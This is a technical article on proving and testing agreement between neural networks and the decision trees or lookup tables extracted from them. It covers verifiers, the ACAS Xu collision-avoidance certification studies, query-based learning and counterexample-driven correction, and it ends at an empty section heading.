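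To draw an input from a leaf box with limits s_i and t_i, they first adjust the weight of each cluster to

φ_j × Π [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)],

where the product runs over all features and Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve below u. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, they pick a cluster at random and draw each feature from its bell curve, cut off at the leaf's limits. Every draw therefore lands in the leaf. An older method drew from the whole distribution and discarded inputs outside the leaf, so it produced very few for leaves deep in the tree.

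Suppose the inputs in the running example form two equally common clusters, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9), with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature. The second cluster supplies only about 5% of the draws in leaf A, compared with 50% overall. About four fifths of those draws are counterexamples, so about one in 23 draws from the leaf is a counterexample. If the data contained only the first cluster, fewer than one draw in a billion would be a counterexample, even though counterexamples fill 4% of the leaf's area.

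Features vary independently within each cluster of this model, so it needs many clusters to reproduce a strong correlation. In breast cancer data, for example, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66.4% of the generated inputs were unusually far from any real record. Preserving the correlation lowered this to 11.7%.

Preserving correlations doesn't make inputs valid, however. On census data, 72.9% of the records that Burger generated with independent noise broke a physical constraint, and so did 73.2% of those with the correlations preserved. Most people have zero capital gains and zero capital losses, and noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in about three quarters of cases. Cutting off the bell curves at zero would prevent negative values, but records that break relations between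 features would still need repair. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) leaves richer models of the input to future work.

One such richer model is a generative model, a network g that turns a short list of random numbers, called a code, into a realistic record or image. The search varies the code z and looks for N(g(z)) ≠ T(g(z)). The searches that used an image generator to find disagreements between two networks varied its codes in this way. To prove agreement, a verifier can treat the generator and the network as one larger network whose input is the code. The proof then covers only what the generator can produce from the allowed codes. A leaf's box also becomes an irregular region of codes, so clipping no longer keeps the search inside a leaf.

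One can search the whole valid domain and then keep only the counterexamples that resemble the data closely enough. This filtering takes less work than training a generator, but it can also discard realistic inputs, depending on the threshold. Burger set a threshold to mark 10% of real records in a calibration sample as unusual. It marked about the same share of other real records, so a filter with that threshold would discard about a tenth of the inputs that occur in practice.

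### Whether unrealistic disagreements matter

One position is that disagreements on unrealistic inputs don't matter to an explanation. The training data contained no such inputs, so the network's answers there are largely accidental, and a tree that reproduced them would need extra leaves that apply to no real person. Burger makes the related point that an explanation of how a model treats plausible records shouldn't silently rely on a different, unconstrained population.

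The opposing argument is that what counts as realistic can change after training. A lender may enter a new market, or a hospital may start to admit younger patients. Bastani and colleagues themselves list such shifts among the problems an explanation should help people diagnose, but an input model fitted to the training data gives little weight to the new cases. An adversary can also choose unlikely inputs. MoEvA2 found a valid input that fooled the lending network for 97.5% of the applications it tried. An applicant or a botnet operator only needs an input that the system will accept, however rare it was in the training data.

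The answer to this dispute depends largely on what the tree is for. Someone who wants a summary of past decisions can reasonably ignore a disagreement on inputs far from any past case. But people also read trees to learn what would happen if one feature changed. The tree with the single test "x1 above 0.75", which had perfect fidelity on data with x1 = x2, gives the wrong answer about someone whose x2 rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while x1 stays at 0.7. Such a person looks unrealistic only because the two features have always changed together. When the tree will replace the network or support a safety claim, the case for ignoring valid but unlikely inputs is weak.

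Invalid inputs are easier to judge, because they matter only if the system accepts them. *TabularBench* assumes a system that checks each input and quarantines any that violate a constraint, so a disagreement on such an input has no effect. Without that check, a typing error can produce a negative income, and both models will still return an answer. The valid domain should then include every input the system accepts, even a negative income.

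## Proving agreement one leaf at a time

Because an axis-aligned tree gives one answer throughout each leaf box, a proof of agreement can deal with one leaf at a time. Let B be the box of a leaf, t its class and D the valid domain. Every valid input lies in exactly one box, so the network and the tree agree on all of D exactly when, for every leaf,

N(x) = t for every x that lies in both B and D.

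The tree contributes only the limits of the box and the class t to this condition, so what remains is to check whether the network answers t for every input in the box. Researchers already build verifiers for this kind of question, mostly to prove that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. Those proofs use a small box around one input, whereas here the box is defined by the limits of a leaf.

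With k classes, each leaf needs k − 1 comparisons. For every other class j, the verifier has to show that the score s_t stays above s_j throughout the box, or at least equal to it if ties go to t. The tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained to choose among 219 switching actions has 100 leaves, which would require 21,800 comparisons. These are independent and can run on many computers at once. A bound on the scores that holds throughout an internal node's box also holds in every leaf below it. If class j can't win anywhere in that larger box, one comparison there replaces the separate comparisons with j in the leaves below.

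Any further constraints in D go to the verifier along with the box. The same method works for an oblique tree, but some boundaries of a leaf's region are slanted, so the verifier has to accept linear inequalities as well as ranges.

### Refuting the opposite

Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, checked rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C". The method, validity interval analysis, gives every unit's output a lower and an upper limit. To test a rule, it sets the input limits to the rule's box and the output limits to the wrong class. It then tightens all the limits by linear programming, forwards and backwards through the layers. If a lower limit ends up above its upper limit, no input in the box can produce the wrong class, so the rule is true. Thrun suggested decision-tree learning as one source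 of rules to check.

The method proves agreement on leaf C of the running example in one step. The tree outputs 1 there, so the network disagrees only if it outputs 0, which it does when x1 + x2 is at most 1.5. Since x2 is above 0.75 in leaf C, x1 would have to be below 0.75. But x1 is also above 0.75 everywhere in the leaf, so no such input exists.

In leaf A the wrong class is 1, which requires x1 + x2 to exceed 1.5. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be above 0.5, and since x1 is at most 0.75, x2 must be above 0.75. These limits don't contradict each other, so they don't prove agreement, but they narrow the search to a small box that contains all of leaf A's counterexamples. Counterexamples fill half of the box, so a random draw from it finds a counterexample 50% of the time, compared with about 4% for a draw from the whole leaf.

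Thrun applied the method to a robot arm with five joints, to describe which joint positions would make the arm hit the table it stands on. The program started from a random position, proved a rule for that single point, and expanded the point into a larger and larger box as long as the proof succeeded. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of the space of joint positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions cover very little of the space. Because that boundary curves, no finite number of boxes can cover the whole space.

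The analysis can also fail to prove rules that are true. Thrun attributed this to the linear programs, which handle each layer of weights separately and so produce limits that are too loose.

### Bounds and cases

A network with a single input x between 0 and 1 shows how cautious limits arise and how to tighten them. Let class 1 have the score

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

let class 0 always have the score 0.6, and let the tree have one leaf, which answers 0. As x rises from 0 to 0.5, y rises from 0 to 0.5, and then it stays there. The network therefore always answers 0, and a verifier should be able to prove the leaf.

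The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. Since the upper bound is more than 0.6, the check is inconclusive. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

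Linear relaxation preserves part of that connection. Write b for ReLU(x − 0.5). Its graph is a bent line, and the relaxation replaces it with the triangle

b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.5, b ≤ 0.5x.

The first unit is never off, so y = x − b. A linear program over the triangle gives the true range of y, 0 to 0.5, which proves agreement on this leaf. DeepPoly, a verifier of this kind, saves time by keeping only one of the two lower limits on b. If it keeps b ≥ x − 0.5, it still gets an upper limit of 0.5 on y. If it keeps b ≥ 0, the upper limit rises to 1 and the check is inconclusive.

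Splitting into two cases at x = 0.5 removes the approximation and gives the exact range of y. When x is at most 0.5, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 0.5. When x is at least 0.5, the unit is on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

A mixed-integer program passes the cases to a solver. It adds a variable d, which is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.5, b ≤ 0.5d, b ≤ x − 0.5d.

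With d = 0, these conditions force b to be 0, and with d = 1 they force b to be x − 0.5. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, they allow exactly the points in the triangle. The solver can therefore start with this relaxation and set d to 0 or 1 only if that doesn't settle the question.

Relaxation alone is not always enough to prove agreement on a leaf. The two-unit network from the conversion by hand gives class 0 the score 0 and class 1 the score h1 − 2·h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.75). In leaf B of the running example, x1 is above 0.75, x2 is at most 0.75, and the tree outputs class 0.

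| Method | Upper limit on the score of class 1 in leaf B | Verdict |
|--|--|--|
| Intervals | 0.25 | None |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1875 | None |
| Two cases for h1 | 0 | Proof |

The unit h2 is on throughout the leaf, so only h1 has to be split into cases. The score is −2(x1 − 0.75) when h1 is off and x2 − x1 when h1 is on, and it is negative in both cases. The leaf therefore agrees with the two-unit network everywhere, although it disagrees with the running example's one-unit network in a triangular region.

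If n units can be either on or off within a box, there may be 2^n cases, which is more than a million for 20 units. Verifiers are designed to avoid checking most of them. They first use bounds to find the units that are always on or always off within the box. Then they split one undecided unit at a time, recompute the bounds, and stop as soon as the bounds prove the claim.

Cutting the box into smaller pieces also works. In the one-input example, intervals prove agreement on the leaf once the pieces are 1/16 wide, because the intervals then overestimate y by at most 1/16 on each piece. This method suits networks with few inputs, since cutting every feature into 16 pieces would produce 256 boxes for two features but about a trillion for ten.

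### Ties and open limits

In the running example, z = x1 + x2 − 1.5 is a weighted sum of features that vary independently within a box, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range. It therefore gives the same results as the earlier linear programs, with counterexamples in leaves A and B and a proof for leaf C. In a larger network, an upper limit above 0 would not prove that a counterexample exists, because the bound could be too loose.

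The proof for leaf C depends on excluding the leaf's lower limits. A verifier that includes them in the box raises the same false alarm at (0.75, 0.75) as a linear programming solver. Running both models at that corner shows that the alarm is false but doesn't prove anything about the rest of the leaf, so the verifier has to accept strict inequalities or maximise the distance from both thresholds, as before. If the features have only two decimals, the box can start at 0.76, where z is at least 0.02. With continuous features, this would leave a strip of the leaf unchecked.

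The verifier must also handle tied scores correctly. Over most of leaf A, both classes have the score 0 and the tie goes to class 0. The verifier should search for an input where class 1 scores strictly higher than class 0, because a search that also accepts ties can return (0.2, 0.3), where both models predict class 0. Counting every tie as a failure would be safe, but then no part of leaf A could pass, even though the models agree on about 96% of it.

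### A lookup table in the tree's place

Aviation researchers have run this kind of check on a large scale, with a lookup table instead of a tree. The table comes from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, the drone's own speed, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in altitude, and the previous advice. For each combination of inputs, the table determines one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

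The table takes up gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked whether these networks satisfy particular safety properties, such as advising a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. The paper's solver, also called Reluplex, can leave many units undecided and splits a unit only when it has to.

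In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) wanted to show that the networks give the table's answers, because regulators already accept the table. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. With both speeds fixed and the time set to zero, this made 304,000 boxes with three features each. A box passes if every answer the network gives anywhere in the box also appears in the table at one of the box's corners.

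DeepPoly ran first and took 14 to 16 minutes for each of three sets of networks. The complete solvers Reluplex and Planet then spent another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly had not resolved. DeepPoly was quick where one answer was clearly best. In most of the slow boxes, the system orders a turn.

Damour and colleagues kept the table's entries for the boxes that failed. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in a failed box. It uses the table in those boxes and the network everywhere else.

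Published figures differ on how many boxes failed. Each box takes 24 bytes to store, so reported storage sizes can be converted to box counts. Damour and colleagues report 974 kB for the original networks, or about 40,600 boxes, but only about 4 kB, or about 170 boxes, for each of the two sets of networks they trained themselves. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for 162 kB and 39 kB, which would be 6,750 and 1,625 boxes. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), a set of slides by one of Damour's co-authors, gives results for the original networks and three others, with 49,330 boxes left unproved for the original networks.

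| Networks | Time for 304,000 boxes | Boxes proved | Time with varying speeds | Boxes proved |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Original | 5 days | 84% | Over a year | Not given |
| "Adversarial" | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| "Corner" | 32 hours | 90% | Over a month | Not given |
| "Deellip" | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

Letting the two speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121, from 304,000 to 36.8 million, because the table has 12 values for each speed and so 11 intervals between them. The running time also depends heavily on the networks being checked. The same 304,000 boxes took 26 minutes for one set of networks and five days for another. The fastest set's name suggests that it was trained with deel-lip, a library for training networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. This limit makes it easier to bound the outputs over a box, which probably explains the speed.

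### Why passing can be weaker than agreement

In 87% of the boxes, the table has the same answer at every corner, and the test requires the network to give that answer throughout the box. In the remaining 13%, the test allows the network to give any of the corner answers at any point.

The difference can be large. Suppose a table stores the running example's tree answers at multiples of 0.25 and gives every other input the answer of the nearest entry. In the box where both features lie between 0.75 and 1, the table's answer is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. The network outputs 1 everywhere in this box except at the corner (0.75, 0.75). The box passes because both answers appear at its corners. But the table outputs 1 only in the quarter of the box nearest to (1, 1), so the models disagree on the other three quarters.

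This weaker test makes some sense for a lookup table, because its entries alone don't determine an answer between grid points. Some versions of the system use the nearest entry, while others interpolate the scores. In a tree, however, each leaf has only one answer, so requiring the network's answers to lie within the leaf's set of answers is the same as requiring exact agreement.

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test to a related system for small drones. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same answer into boxes, typically about 71,000 for each network, and used the solver Marabou to check that the network gave that answer everywhere in the box. When a box failed, their program kept cutting it into smaller pieces and checking those until each side was down to 5%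 of the feature's full range. It then reported what share of the box's volume it had proved.

The same procedure gives a partial proof for leaf A. After cuts at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.75, only the small box that contains the counterexamples still fails, so agreement is proved on 91.7% of the leaf. Cutting that box further brings the proved share closer to 95.8%, the share on which the models agree.

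Irfan and colleagues checked 36,375 randomly chosen boxes, about 1% of the total, for 45 networks. The median network gave the right answer in 99.66% of the volume, and the worst in 67.03%. These figures exclude the gaps between boxes, where the table's answer changes and disagreements are most likely. At the table's grid points, including those near the changes, the networks matched only 94.4% of the answers.

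Disagreements with the table weren't necessarily dangerous. In a separate proof, Irfan and colleagues assumed constant speeds, exact turn rates and an intruder that doesn't turn. They showed that the networks would keep the two aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reached the same altitude. The same analysis could guarantee only 781 feet for the table.

### Checking every entry

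If a network has few inputs, we can check every case instead of proving properties of boxes. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to a grid before it reaches the network, then running the network on every grid point. The network never receives any other input, so these runs cover every output it can produce.

Christensen and colleagues did this for simplified horizontal and vertical versions of the collision avoidance system, which have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points, respectively. The networks matched the original table at 99.65% of the points on average for the horizontal version and 97.77% for the vertical one. A small table supplies the correct answers for the remaining points, so the combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. In flight, the system uses the answer from the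 nearest grid point, so it is guaranteed to agree with the original table between grid points only if that table is used the same way. With ten features of 40 values each, the grid would have about 10^16 points, too many to check one by one.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for networks by storing the lookup tables as binary decision diagrams, which are trees of yes-or-no tests with identical subtrees merged. They write each state as 30 bits, and the diagram tests one bit at a time. They number neighbouring values so that their codes differ in a single bit, which makes neighbouring states more likely to share a subtree. Reordering the tests also cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

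Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and an exhaustive comparison confirmed that the diagrams give the correct answer for every entry. The diagrams are smaller partly because they store only the best answer, while the tables also store a score for each possible answer. The diagrams therefore can't handle encounters with several aircraft, which require the system to combine scores.

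Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the original networks with the tables at every entry. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57% to 70% of the turn commands. A high overall fidelity would have hidden this difference, because most entries are "clear of conflict".

They then used the diagrams to check the ten safety properties from the Reluplex study. Combining two diagrams shows directly whether any state violates a property, without the reasoning about ReLU units that a solver for networks requires. Four of the ten properties fail in at least one of the tables, including some that Katz and colleagues had verified on a few of the networks. Proving a property of a network therefore doesn't prove it of the table the network copies, unless the two agree wherever the property applies.

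### Putting both models in one query

Instead of checking one leaf at a time, one can describe both models to a solver and ask for an input on which they differ. A mixed-integer program can represent the running example's tree with one variable per leaf, each 0 or 1:

q_A + q_B + q_C = 1,

x1 ≤ 1 − 0.25·q_A, x1 ≥ 0.75·(q_B + q_C),

x2 ≤ 1 − 0.25·q_B, x2 ≥ 0.75·q_C.

Setting q_A to 1 restricts the input to leaf A, where x1 is at most 0.75, and the other leaf variables work the same way. The open limits of leaves B and C must be handled as described above. The solver then searches for an input where the network outputs 1 and q_C is 0, or where the network outputs 0 and q_C is 1. If it fixes the leaf variables first, it solves the three leaf problems one after another. It may also rule out several leaves at once, which is the main reason to use a single query.

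DTSemNet, the encoding by Panda and colleagues, turns the tree into a ReLU network with two units per test. A verifier can then check both networks as one larger network with shared inputs. This suits tools that accept only networks, but it adds units that may need splitting. The tree with 249 leaves has 248 tests, so the encoding would add 496 units, while the leaf-by-leaf check adds none. When an input lies exactly on a test's threshold, the highest-scoring leaves on either side of that test also tie, so the query needs a rule for ties.

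Comparing two networks in this way can produce loose bounds even when the networks are identical. Suppose each consists of the single unit ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, but interval arithmetic bounds the difference only between −0.5 and 0.5. Linear relaxation narrows this to between −0.25 and 0.25, but no further, because it allows the two units to take different values inside the same triangle.

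The tool VeryDiff, by Teuber, Kern and colleagues, avoids much of this loss by bounding the differences between corresponding units directly. In the example, the inputs to the two units differ by zero, so their outputs do too. VeryDiff can also limit the claim to inputs on which one network is confident. It works best for a network and a slightly altered copy, in which most units have a close counterpart. The units of a tree encoded as a network don't naturally correspond to those of the original network, so VeryDiff may help little there. The leaf-by-leaf check doesn't need corresponding units because the tree's answer is constant in each box.

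The website of the annual VNN-COMP, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists ONNX as the format for networks and VNN-LIB as the format for the properties to check. The older version of VNN-LIB can easily express the check for one leaf, which needs only limits on the inputs and a condition on the scores, but a joint query about two models required merging them into one network first. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in a query, so a network and an encoded tree can stay in separate files.

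### What verifiers can handle

A readable tree has far fewer leaves than the aircraft tables have boxes, so it needs fewer queries. But its boxes are usually larger, so more of the network's units can be either on or off within each box.

Measurements by Irfan and colleagues give a rough idea of the time needed for a small network. Their network had five inputs and 150 hidden units, and some of their boxes covered a large part of the input range. The median box took 3 seconds and the mean was 14 seconds. At 14 seconds per leaf, a tree with 249 leaves would take about an hour. But of the 36,375 boxes, 98 did not finish within 20 minutes on four processor threads, and the last three needed up to 45 minutes on 96 threads.

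Results from the verification competition are harder to apply to trees. The competition has had more than 100 benchmarks over the years, according to its website, but the teams that enter tools vote on which ones to include. A tool's success rate shows how well it handles those networks and input sets, and the input sets may be very different from the leaves of a particular tree. It is more direct to time the verifier on a few of the tree's largest leaves, which tend to have the most undecided units.

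If a gradient search first looks for disagreements in every leaf, the verifier has to check only the leaves where the search found none. On those leaves, it can start with bounds that are quick to compute and use case splitting last, as in the ACAS Xu study.

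## Using disagreements to correct the tree

A counterexample shows where the tree is wrong, so it can also help to correct the tree. Repeated corrections form a loop:

1. Build a tree from inputs that the network has labelled.
2. Look for a valid input on which the network and the tree disagree.
3. If there is one, revise the tree so that it gives the network's answer there, and go back to step 2.
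4. Stop when the check finds no counterexample or the tree reaches a size limit.

One way to revise the tree is to add the counterexample to the training data and grow a new tree. A single example among thousands may not change the tree, so it helps to run the network on more inputs nearby and add those too. The new tree may also disagree with the network where the old one agreed. Running every earlier counterexample on each new tree catches some of these errors and takes almost no time.

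One can also split only the leaf that contains the counterexample. All other leaves keep their boxes and classes, so any agreement a verifier has proved there still holds, and only the new leaves need checking.

### One correction in the running example

The linear program for leaf A returned the counterexample (0.75, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the tree outputs 0. Adding one test can't correct this leaf. Wherever we split it, on x1 or on x2, the network outputs 0 on at least two thirds of each part, so both parts would keep class 0.

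Two tests are enough. We find their thresholds by lowering both features together from the counterexample until the network's output changes, which happens at (0.625, 0.875). If x1 is above 0.625 and x2 is above 0.875, their sum is above 1.5, so the network outputs 1 throughout that box. Testing x1 and then x2 against these thresholds splits leaf A into three leaves.

| Leaf | Box | Tree's answer | Area | Area of disagreement |
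|--|--|--|--|--|
| A1 | x1 at most 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.0078 |
| A2 | x1 above 0.625 and at most 0.75, x2 at most 0.875 | 0 | 0.1094 | 0.0078 |
| A3 | x1 above 0.625 and at most 0.75, x2 above 0.875 | 1 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| B | x1 above 0.75, x2 at most 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0313 |
| C | x1 and x2 both above 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Disagreement falls from 6.25% of the square to 4.69%. The mirror-image correction in leaf B reduces it to 3.125% and brings the tree to seven leaves. In a larger network, the scores may not rise with every feature, so the new box could still contain inputs of the other class and needs its own check.

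On the continuous square, the loop never reaches full agreement, because the tree's boundary can only follow the sloping line as a staircase. Each correction replaces one triangle of disagreement with two, each a quarter of its area. To halve the total disagreement, we have to correct every triangle, and the number of triangles doubles each time. Getting below 0.1% takes 126 corrections and produces a tree with 255 leaves. But if both features are multiples of 0.25, the two corrections above remove the only counterexamples, and the loop ends with a tree that matches the network on all 25 inputs.

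### Learning a tree exactly

In Angluin's model, a learner can make membership and equivalence queries, and it succeeds when its candidate equals the unknown function on every input. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, reviews results for yes-or-no features. With both kinds of query, known algorithms learn a decision tree exactly in polynomial time if its number of leaves is polynomial in the number of features n. With random examples alone, the algorithms Servedio reviews take time n^O(log s) for a tree with s leaves, even if the result only has to be approximately right. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) lists finite automata and some geometric objects among the other classes that can be learned with both kinds of query.

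Membership queries can isolate features that affect the network's answer. Suppose that two inputs reach the same leaf of the tree but get different answers from the network, and that they differ in 1,000 features. Changing half of these features in one input to their values in the other, then running the network again, shows which half to search next. About ten such queries produce two inputs that differ in only one feature and still get different answers. The network therefore uses that feature inside this leaf, so the feature is a natural choice for the next test.

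A learner doesn't need equivalence queries if the target function is known to be a tree of depth at most d. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) gives a randomized algorithm that uses about 4^d + 2^d log n membership queries, ignoring a factor polynomial in d on the first term. Any algorithm needs at least about 2^d log n. The paper's deterministic algorithm needs more queries than the randomized one and outputs a polynomial equal to the tree, not the tree itself.

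One of their lemmas helps explain why knowing the depth is so useful. It shows that any yes-or-no combination of two trees of depth d is a tree of depth at most 2d. The function that is 1 wherever the two trees differ is one such combination. If the trees differ anywhere, they differ on every input that reaches some leaf of this combined tree, and the path to that leaf fixes at most 2d features. Two trees that differ at all therefore differ on at least one in 4^d inputs. At depth 4 this is one in 256, so 767 random inputs would reveal a difference with 95% confidence.

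A trained network has no such limit, because it need not equal any small tree. With 64 yes-or-no features, the network could differ from the candidate tree on only one of about 18 billion billion inputs. Angluin's model avoids this difficulty by assuming a teacher that always answers equivalence queries correctly. The systems below differ mainly in what they use in place of that teacher.

### What replaces the perfect teacher

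Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN uses only membership queries. It grows a tree as follows.

1. Run the network on all training examples to label them.
2. Choose the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node.
3. Generate extra inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to that node, until there are at least 1,000 examples. Draw each feature separately from its distribution in the training data.
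4. Find the best test of a single feature, then try to improve it by turning it into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Run the network on more inputs for each new branch. Make the branch a leaf if nearly all of them get the same answer, and otherwise put it in the queue for splitting.
6. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 tests.

In the running example, the value in step 2 is a leaf's area of disagreement, so TREPAN would turn to leaf B once leaf A is corrected.

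The table compares TREPAN with the networks it copied and with C4.5, a standard tree-building algorithm that learned directly from the data.

| Data | TREPAN's fidelity | Average tests per tree | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN | Accuracy: C4.5 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
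| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

TREPAN never checks the finished tree over the whole domain. In these experiments, a branch became a leaf once TREPAN had established with 95% confidence that the network gave the same answer for at least 95% of the branch's inputs, so the leaf could still disagree with the network on one input in twenty. Branches still in the queue when the tree reached its size limit didn't have to pass this test. To check the tree afterwards, a verifier would also have to handle the m-of-n tests, which can spread the inputs that reach one leaf across several boxes.

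*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) checks each candidate as a whole, but its candidates are finite automata rather than trees. An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads a sequence. A recurrent network also reads a sequence step by step, but its memory is a list of numbers. Angluin's L* algorithm proposes the automata.

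To check a candidate, the method builds a second automaton directly from the network by dividing the possible contents of the network's memory into regions. It starts with a single region and explores the two automata side by side. When they conflict, it runs the network on the sequences involved. If the candidate is wrong on one of them, the method returns that sequence to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one.

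Every counterexample is therefore real. But the two automata can agree with each other and both differ from the network, so acceptance does not prove that the automaton matches the network. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

Even so, the method found far more disagreements than random sampling did. Weiss and colleagues trained two common types of recurrent network, GRU and LSTM, to recognise sequences with balanced parentheses, and gave each method 400 seconds.

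| Network | Equivalence check | Agreement with the network on training sequences | Deepest nesting learned |
|--|--|--|--|
| GRU | Second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

For the GRU, each counterexample from the second automaton took less than 11 seconds to find. One was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although it had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training sequences.

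For some networks, a solver can answer equivalence queries perfectly. In a binarized network, each input and hidden-unit output can take only two values, so we can express a difference between the network and a candidate as a logical formula. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula.

*BDD4BNN* (2021) compares its method with a learning-based one that uses a SAT solver in this way. The learner produces a binary decision diagram, the format in which Boniol and colleagues stored the aircraft tables. The diagram matches the network exactly on a chosen region, such as all images that differ from a given image in at most six pixels. Learning the diagram for such a region took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs, five hidden units and two outputs. BDD4BNN translates the network directly, without a learning loop, and took about 3 seconds for a larger network.

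The region contains about 83 million inputs, so one could also run such a small network on all of them. The diagram is also not a tree, and converting it to one can make it much larger.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines random sampling with an exact check of the copy. The copy is a register automaton, which can store numbers from a sequence and compare later numbers with them. In each round, the method draws 600 new sequences and allows at most 30 disagreements with the network. Where the two models agree on a sequence, an exact checker looks for a small change to it that changes the automaton's answer. The method then runs the network on the changed sequence. If the network's answer changes too, the run ends with evidence that the network is sensitive to small changes. If it doesn't, the changed sequence is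 a counterexample that helps train the next automaton.

Of 190 runs, 38 ended with an accepted automaton, 142 with the network judged sensitive, and 10 without a verdict after ten rounds. In the 180 runs that reached a verdict, the exact checker supplied 1,837 counterexamples. Accepted automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the sampled sequences. The guarantee is weaker because it must account for repeated tests. For ten rounds of 600 draws each, the paper's bound guarantees 90% fidelity with only 50% confidence. Restoring 95% confidence would take 1,060 draws per round.

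The same method would be simple to apply to a tree, because the thresholds already show where the tree's answer changes. Learning new automata took 92% of the running time and the exact checks only 2.8%. With a tree, the checks would probably take a larger share, because growing a small tree is quick and proving that it agrees with a network can be slow.

### Which counterexample the check returns

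Some counterexamples lead to much better corrections than others. In leaf A, starting from (0.75, 1) removed half of the disagreement. Another counterexample, (0.51, 0.995), lies near the tip of the same triangle. Lowering both features from there puts the new corner at (0.5075, 0.9925), which removes only 6% of the leaf's disagreement. The gradient search ended near (0.686, 0.814), and using that point as the corner would remove 38%. At least in this example, the search is therefore worth continuing to the largest margin before the leaf is split.

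*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. Suppose exactly one of n inputs has the answer 1, and the learner has to guess which. After a wrong guess there are two counterexamples, the guessed input and the correct one. A teacher who always returns the guessed input rules out only one candidate at a time, so the learner may need n − 1 queries. If the teacher picks one of the two at random, each wrong guess has a 50% chance of revealing the correct input, so the learner makes about two wrong guesses on average, however large n is.

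Braverman and colleagues prove that, for a finite class of candidates that includes the correct function, the best learner needs on average a number of queries at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the class. This is the largest d for which one can arrange inputs in a complete binary tree of depth d so that every possible sequence of answers fits some candidate. The bound holds if swapping the learner's candidate with the correct function would not change which counterexample the teacher returns, or the probabilities with which it chooses one. Picking a disagreement at random meets this condition, and so does returning the first disagreement in a fixed list of inputs.

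The result doesn't predict how many rounds correcting a tree will take. Checking the leaves in order and stopping at the first failure doesn't meet the condition, because the order depends on the tree. Maximising the network's margin doesn't meet it either. The class of trees is also infinite if thresholds can take any real value.

The guessing example still suggests looking for both kinds of error. Suppose a tree has a small box of class 1 in the wrong place. Counterexamples inside the box show only that the box is wrong, while a counterexample outside it, where the network outputs 1 and the tree outputs 0, shows where a box is missing.

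Correcting a counterexample can also make the copy larger without making it much better. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often had this effect on their automata, so their method returns the shortest one available. In a tree, correcting a disagreement in a tiny region can add as many new leaves as correcting one in a large region. The loop can estimate how much disagreement each failing leaf contains by running the network on random inputs from that leaf, then correct the worst leaf first, as TREPAN does.

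### When to stop

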